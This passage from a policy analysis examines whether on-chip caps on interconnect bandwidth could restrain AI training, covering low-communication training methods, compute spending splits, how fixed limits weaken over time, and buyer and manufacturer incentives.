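*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why a trainer needs to send its workers only a small share of the weights after each update. The trainer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but the calculations that produce text use a 16-bit version, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit version changes. A typical reinforcement learning update moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take about 13 updates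 in the same direction. After any one update, about 99% of the 16-bit weights are unchanged. The trainer sends the other 1% and their positions, and the workers end up with the same weights as if they had received a full copy.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured this on five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Over 400 updates, the share of unchanged weights stayed above 98% at every step. For the largest model, the transfer shrank from 14 GB to 140 MB, and a live deployment over the public internet also reduced it more than 100-fold. They did not test models close to the size of DeepSeek-V3. The reduction also depends on very small updates, so it would not carry over to pre-training, where developers usually change the weights much faster.

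Several groups have built tools of this kind. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a similar saving and is aimed partly at trainers and workers in different data centres. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reviews four others, including one that sends changes to workers over long-distance networks. A regulator should therefore assume that any competent developer can build one.

The table gives the time that INTELLECT-2's trainer would need to send one set of weights, assuming a 100-fold saving.

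| Cap on the trainer's pod | All weights (62 GB) | Changes only (0.62 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 5.7 days | 83 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1 GB/s | 62 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

At 1 MB/s, sending the changes would take less than half of a 22-minute round, so the cap would not slow the run. Only one copy has to leave the pod, because relay servers outside can pass it on to the workers, as they did in INTELLECT-2. The run would send about 1.7 GB per hour, which is below the 2 GB that would set off Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alert.

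A 1 MB/s cap would still slow a run with a much larger model. With 671 billion weights, the changes come to about 13 GB, which would take 3.7 hours per transfer. A run with 400 transfers would need two months to send the changes, or 17 years to send full copies. Under BIS's limit of 1 GB/s, a full copy would take only 22 minutes, the length of an INTELLECT-2 round.

The trainer itself is harder to spread over several pods. Miahi and Belilovsky also compressed the traffic between groups of trainer chips, combining their method with DiLoCo, which has the groups exchange data less often. For a 7-billion-weight model, each group sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB, and the results matched plain DiLoCo. But at 1 MB/s each exchange would take half an hour, and in their example the groups train for only 50 seconds between exchanges.

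A strict cap would therefore tend to keep the trainer inside one pod, which limits the number of workers it can use. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a 72-GPU trainer would keep about 320 worker GPUs busy, or somewhat more, since chips generating text usually run further below their peak speed. That is small by the standards of leading developers. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share of compute to grow as models reason for longer, so each trainer could then support more workers.

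An auditor might also notice how often a pod receives new weights. A pod that serves customers rarely needs them, so three updates an hour would look suspicious. If all weights had to pass through a server that the auditor trusts, frequent updates would be obvious. A developer could try to disguise the weight changes as prompts and answers. Averaged over a round, the changes amount to 0.47 MB/s, about two-thirds of the rate at which a busy 72-GPU rack would send out text. The auditor could not detect them from bandwidth alone and would have to examine the content.

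### Adapters, synthetic data and small experiments

Developers can make fine-tuning much less demanding by freezing the model and training a small addition to it. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they add two thin matrices alongside each large one. An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix has 64 million entries, while two 8,000 by 16 matrices have 256,000 in total, 250 times fewer.

If every matrix in a 671-billion-weight model shrank in that proportion, the gradient would fall from 1,342 GB to about 5.4 GB. At 1 MB/s, an exchange would take an hour and a half instead of 15 days. Exchanging once every 100 steps would bring the average exchange time below a minute per step, and compression could remove most of the remaining delay. The trainer in a reinforcement-learning run could also send only the strips to the workers.

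LoRA adapts an existing model, and most LoRA jobs would fit in one pod anyway. It's unclear whether a developer could use similar methods to pre-train a strong model from scratch. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the questions that need investigation.

Generating synthetic data, text that a model writes for another model to learn from, is inference. Suppose a 72-GPU pod writes 360,000 tokens per second, half the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume for a busy pod's reading and writing combined. The pod would send 0.72 MB/s. At that rate, 100 pods could write as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on in about five days. A bandwidth cap can't separate synthetic data generation from a busy public service.

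The same applies when the text comes from a competitor's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. At 2,000 tokens each, these would come to 52 GB, which would take 14 hours to cross a 1 MB/s link.

Experiments small enough to fit inside a pod send no data across its boundary. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, counting 250 billion per token. A trial with a hundredth of that computation would take a 72-GPU Blackwell rack about six days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Developers test many of their ideas at roughly this scale or below, but some tests need to be much larger and would be limited by the cap.

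### How developers divide their computing

The size of this gap depends on how much of a developer's computing falls into it. Published figures separate serving from research fairly well but seldom separate pre-training from reinforcement learning. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, Denain and Wu's estimates of final training runs, and figures from Anthropic's stock-market filing.

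| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Final training runs, as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | No estimate |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | No estimate |
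| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not included | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not included | 12.3% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which counts the company's internal use of Claude as research. Anthropic runs all its work on shared chips and does not disclose how it decides the split.

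In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs, which produce the models it releases, took up only about 7% of all the computing it paid for. This estimate includes both pre-training and later training. Most of the rest of its research budget went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. The large pre-training runs that a cap targets may therefore be a small part of what a developer does with its chips.

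Denain and Wu add some reasons for caution. The shares measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it. OpenAI's 2024 totals rest partly on projections the company had shown investors. Some of the experiments must also have needed several pods, and a cap would slow those too.

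There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the computing used for the underlying model. Synthetic data and automated research seem to be growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will eventually devote 20% of its computing to synthetic data and 35% to experiments. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That use includes running experiments and generating training data.

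### Permitted work that a cap would harm

A cap can also block work that nobody wants to stop, such as weather modeling and other scientific computing. There seem to be no published measurements of these programs under a bandwidth cap, but a rough calculation suggests that the largest simulations would run much more slowly.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one changes in steps of a few seconds. Each cell depends on its neighbours, so when several pods divide the atmosphere between them, they must exchange the values along their borders at every step. If ten pods simulate the whole Earth with cells one kilometre wide, stacked in 100 layers, each pod covers about 51 million columns of air and has a border about 28,600 columns long. With ten four-byte values per cell, each pod sends 114 MB per step.

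A ten-day forecast in ten-second steps needs 86,400 of these exchanges, or almost 10 TB from each pod. Sending that much would take under three hours at 1 GB/s but 114 days at 1 MB/s. Real models often exchange more than one row of cells, and some exchange data among all processors at every step. The cap would barely affect the many simulations that fit in one pod, including sets of smaller forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

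Academic clusters are vulnerable to these limits because universities often buy servers a few at a time. A laboratory might own eight servers, each with eight H100s. If every server were a separate fixed set, training a model with 7 billion weights across them would mean sending a 14 GB gradient at each step, which takes 14 seconds at 1 GB/s and almost four hours at 1 MB/s. All 64 chips, running for a year at 40% of peak speed, would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below the 10²⁴ threshold for banning training in the treaty proposal that Rahman considers. A company that could afford a 72-GPU rack would run the same job inside it.

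A strict cap would also make it harder for commercial services to split a very large model across pods or move long conversations between pods.

A regulator could exempt weather centres and universities or, if the cap were adjustable, raise their limits. Each exemption would create a cluster that could train models at full speed, so someone would have to check what its owner ran on it. The risk of such training is slight for a small university cluster but greater for a national weather centre, which might own thousands of chips.

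### Would stopping new pre-training still matter?

Supporters of a cap can reply that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning start from a pre-trained model. If developers couldn't pre-train larger models, progress would eventually slow, even if they could keep improving the models they had.

INTELLECT-2 gives this argument some support. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which its developer had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. The new model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on programming, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that larger gains would probably need a stronger starting model or better training tasks. A two-week run can't show where the limit lies, though. Later training had made a considerable difference between QwQ-32B and another model they tested, which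 scored only 69.9 on the mathematics test although both were built on the same pre-trained model, Qwen 2.5.

The reply depends on improvements to a fixed base model leveling off before they produce the capabilities a government is worried about. OpenAI's recent models are mixed evidence for this. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model, so a developer can release a new flagship without a larger final training run. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training. That would support the case for a cap only if much of the extra compute went to pre-training. If the extra compute went to reinforcement learning, much of it would be spent generating text, which a cap barely affects.

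The cap's effect also depends on which models developers already have when it starts. A government that acted before anyone had pre-trained a dangerous base model could prevent one. If it acted later, owners of capped chips could still load an existing model, generate attempts in many pods and train it further in a single pod.

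## How a permanent limit ages

A limit built into a chip stays the same for as long as the chip works, while newer chips get faster, developers need less computation for the same result, and governments change their policies. BIS restricted chips based on link bandwidth for only a year, but the H800s that NVIDIA sold under that rule still have 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. American companies can now apply to sell China H200s with 900 GB/s.

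### From the decision to the last chip

A regulator has to set the limit well before the first chip ships. NVIDIA first publicly named the Rubin GPU in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, and design work must have started before that announcement. The chip went into full production in 2026.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time until they make up most of the stock. Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip metering that adds up to five and a half to eight years.

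Release schedules also slip. In March 2025 NVIDIA said it would launch a rack of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, in the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects the rack in 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). NVIDIA responded that its roadmap was "intact". A threshold chosen for the chips of 2027 could easily end up applying to those of 2028.

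Chips can also outlast their first owner's need for them. Tang and Tran (2026) noted in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from an American security think tank, that American data centres were retiring H200s just as the US was allowing their sale to China. If a regulator sets the limit two years before the first sale, the manufacturer sells the chip for two years, and each chip works for five, the last one would retire nine years after the decision.

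### Training inside one pod

A cap on traffic between pods has no effect on a training run that fits inside one pod, so the pod's own computing power determines what its owner can train. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{N \times s \times u}$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each one in operations per second, and *u* is the share of that peak that training achieves. For 128 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at the 40% that Scher and Thiergart assume, this gives

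$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{128 \times 989.5 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 6.3 \text{ years}$$

NVIDIA lists its 72-GPU Rubin rack at 288 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which cuts the run to 2.8 years. In 8-bit arithmetic the rack reaches 1,260 petaflops, and the same run would take seven and a half months.

The true figure for the rack is probably between these two. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits but achieved only about 20% of the H800's 8-bit peak. If the Rubin rack also achieved 20% of its 8-bit peak, it would need 15 months. NVIDIA expects developers to train in 4 bits. It projects in its datasheet that Rubin servers will match the training performance of four times as many B200s, and 4-bit speed has also risen fourfold from the B200 to Rubin.

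It's unclear what the next pod will look like. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, NVIDIA originally announced a Rubin Ultra rack with 5,000 petaflops of 8-bit training speed. The rack was to hold 144 GPUs with four dies each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions reports that NVIDIA has cancelled the four-die design.

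NVIDIA has also shown a pod of 576 ordinary Rubin GPUs, with eight of the current racks joined by optical cables. Ohara (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, suspects that the pod was a makeshift replacement after the first Rubin Ultra prototypes failed. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

| Pod | 16-bit peak (petaflops) | 8-bit peak (petaflops) | Time for 10²⁵ operations at 40% of 16-bit peak | At 40% of 8-bit peak |
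|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 127 | 253 | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 288 | 1,260 | 2.8 years | 7.5 months |
| 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, as first announced | Not given | 5,000 | Not given | 58 days |
| 576 Rubin GPUs in eight linked racks | 2,304 | 10,080 | 4 months | 29 days |

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 H800s and would take one Rubin rack between 12 weeks and a year. A model of V3's size would also fit in the rack's 20.7 TB of GPU memory. Its weights and the running averages that a typical optimiser keeps take up about 12 bytes per weight, or 8 TB.

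### Fewer operations for the same result

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less each year. At the lowest rate, which Scher and Thiergart use, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

The table shows how long one pod would need to match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today. It uses the slower 16-bit times.

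| Years from now | 128 H100s, 3 times less per year | Rubin rack, 3 times less | 128 H100s, 60 times less per year | Rubin rack, 60 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 years | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 11 months | 38 days | 17 days |
| 2 | 8 months | 3.7 months | 15 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | 85 days | 37 days | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |

The highest rate seems very unlikely to last three years. But even at the lowest rate, a set of H100s that seemed harmless when sold could train such a model in under three months by the third year. Over the nine years in the earlier example, the lowest rate would cut the computation needed almost 20,000-fold.

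How much this matters depends on the limit's purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubles about every six months, which is a 64-fold increase in three years. The owner of a sealed pod would therefore fall further and further behind the leading developers, even while learning to train models that were once at the frontier. A permanent cap could keep one country behind another for years, but it is much worse at keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

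Barnett is concerned about dangerous capabilities, and his plan for restraining AI includes restrictions on research that would make training more efficient. He expects compute-based controls to fail eventually without these restrictions, for instance if a single consumer GPU became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A regulator could respond to such progress by lowering the permitted pod size, but that would not shrink pods already sold.

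### Counting chips or counting computing speed

A sealed set of H100s never gets faster, so its limit weakens only as training methods improve. A rule that allows 128 chips per set also weakens whenever a manufacturer releases a faster chip. Rubin's TPP is about 140,000, against 15,832 for the H100, so 128 Rubins have nearly nine times the computing power of 128 H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Rubins would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3.1 years for the H100s.

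That is a gain of about 1.7 times a year over the four years between the two chips. Combined with the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, it weakens a cap on the number of chips about fivefold each year, while a cap on the pod's total TPP weakens only threefold. A TPP cap of about 2 million, the total for 128 H100s, would allow 14 Rubins, and the run would still take about three years. The pod's memory would shrink from 10 TB to 4 TB.

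Manufacturers are also making pods larger. NVIDIA's have grown from eight GPUs to 72, and SemiAnalysis (2026) describes NVIDIA's plans for systems of 576 and 1,152. A rule that allowed each customer "one scale-up network" would therefore weaken even faster than one that allowed a fixed number of chips.

A fixed limit on link speed gets stricter with time because unrestricted chips get faster links. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists NVLink bandwidth per GPU by generation, which rose from 160 GB/s in 2016 to 600 GB/s in 2020 and 3,000 GB/s with Rubin in 2026. BIS's 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s is a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth. Better low-communication training, however, makes a cap on traffic leaving the pod less restrictive.

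### A number that nobody can change

The main argument for a permanent limit is that once it is built into the chip, no later authority has to maintain it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their proposal, slow network equipment that inspectors check, would be easy to abandon if a government's priorities changed. They cite the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example. They think a limit that has to last for decades would need to be more permanent than network equipment.

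American chip policy has already tightened and then loosened. A later administration could have let NVIDIA lift the H800's limit if it had been set in firmware, but not if fuses had directly controlled the links.

A permanent limit is less useful against a state that can make its own chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that on-chip mechanisms would also be less effective if a country spent years building unregulated hardware. By the time the limit's durability mattered most, such a state might no longer need the limited chips.

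The disadvantage is that errors also become permanent, and they get worse with time. A limit that is slightly too loose becomes looser as training methods improve, and one that is slightly too tight becomes more restrictive as models grow. The same limit can have both problems. A pod of 128 H100s has too little memory to serve the six-trillion-weight model in Lucid Computing's example, yet within three years better training methods could let it match a 10²⁵ run in under three months, which the regulator couldn't prevent.

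Scher and Thiergart expect that setting the right limits will be an ongoing process, which favours limits that can change. But regulators may not change them in time. The EU can update its 10²⁵ threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, but the law has no formula for updating it automatically.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by fusing a loose maximum into the chip and applying a tighter, adjustable cap through network equipment. Anyone who reversed the policy or stole the keys to the adjustable cap could then raise the limit only as far as the fused maximum. The regulator would still have to choose that maximum years in advance, but a mistake would do less harm because the tighter cap would normally apply.

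### Buyers have other options

Chinese buyers and officials have not always accepted the chips the United States allowed them to buy. In July 2025, when the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including remote tracking and shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

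A chip with a permanent interconnect limit would probably face similar suspicion. The seller could truthfully say it had no remote control over the limit, but the buyer would have to trust that the hidden circuits did only what the seller described.

Chinese officials treated the H200 similarly, although Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. They also cite reports that Beijing made some import approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio and told companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They think that the H200 may serve as a stopgap while China expands its own production, and that each extra American condition gives buyers another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

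Buyers of limited chips could switch to systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025. Each of its Ascend 910C chips runs 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a third of the speed of a Blackwell GPU, so Huawei joins 384 of them with optical links into one scale-up network. The system has a peak speed of about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack. If training achieved 40% of that 300-petaflop peak, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 2.6 years, about the same as on the newer Rubin rack in 16-bit arithmetic.

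Huawei made up for slower chips by adding more interconnect, which the owner of a fixed set would be unable to do. Huawei's system uses about four times as much power as the Blackwell rack, which a country with plentiful electricity may accept.

Supply limits this substitution more than design does. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule could allow almost a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They also say the H200 still has better software, cluster networking and energy efficiency than Huawei's chips, though careful tuning narrows the gap.

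Capped chips would have a harder time competing in China than the H200. Chinese chips lag mainly in training, so a foreign chip that could only serve models would compete where Chinese chips are strongest. If Chinese companies bought capped chips anyway, they could move their public services onto them and free their uncapped chips for training.

### What the manufacturer stands to gain or lose

Manufacturers would usually rather sell a limited chip than no chip, which is why NVIDIA made the A800, H800 and H20. But building a chip for one market is risky because the rules may change before it sells. After the US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. A chip with a permanent interconnect limit would carry the same risk, because nobody could restore its full speed and sell it elsewhere.

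Fast links are also a large part of what chipmakers advertise. According to Hardwareluxx, AMD's competing rack now offers 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth per GPU, compared with Rubin's 3 TB/s. A company that voluntarily limited its chips would lose customers to its rivals. A government could apply the same limit to every company under its authority, but an American rule would not bind Huawei.

Buyers with no good alternative are more tolerant of limits. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has tested versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 GB of memory, instead of the announced 1 TB, because memory is scarce. One customer reportedly said that memory per GPU was not a top concern and that its long-term relationship with NVIDIA mattered more. NVIDIA could probably sell limited chips to such customers during a shortage, though they would demand larger discounts as supply recovered.

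Once a chip with a permanent limit has shipped, the manufacturer can't sell the buyer a higher limit. If the limit were adjustable, the company could charge for raising it, and would then have a financial reason to lobby the regulator for looser limits.
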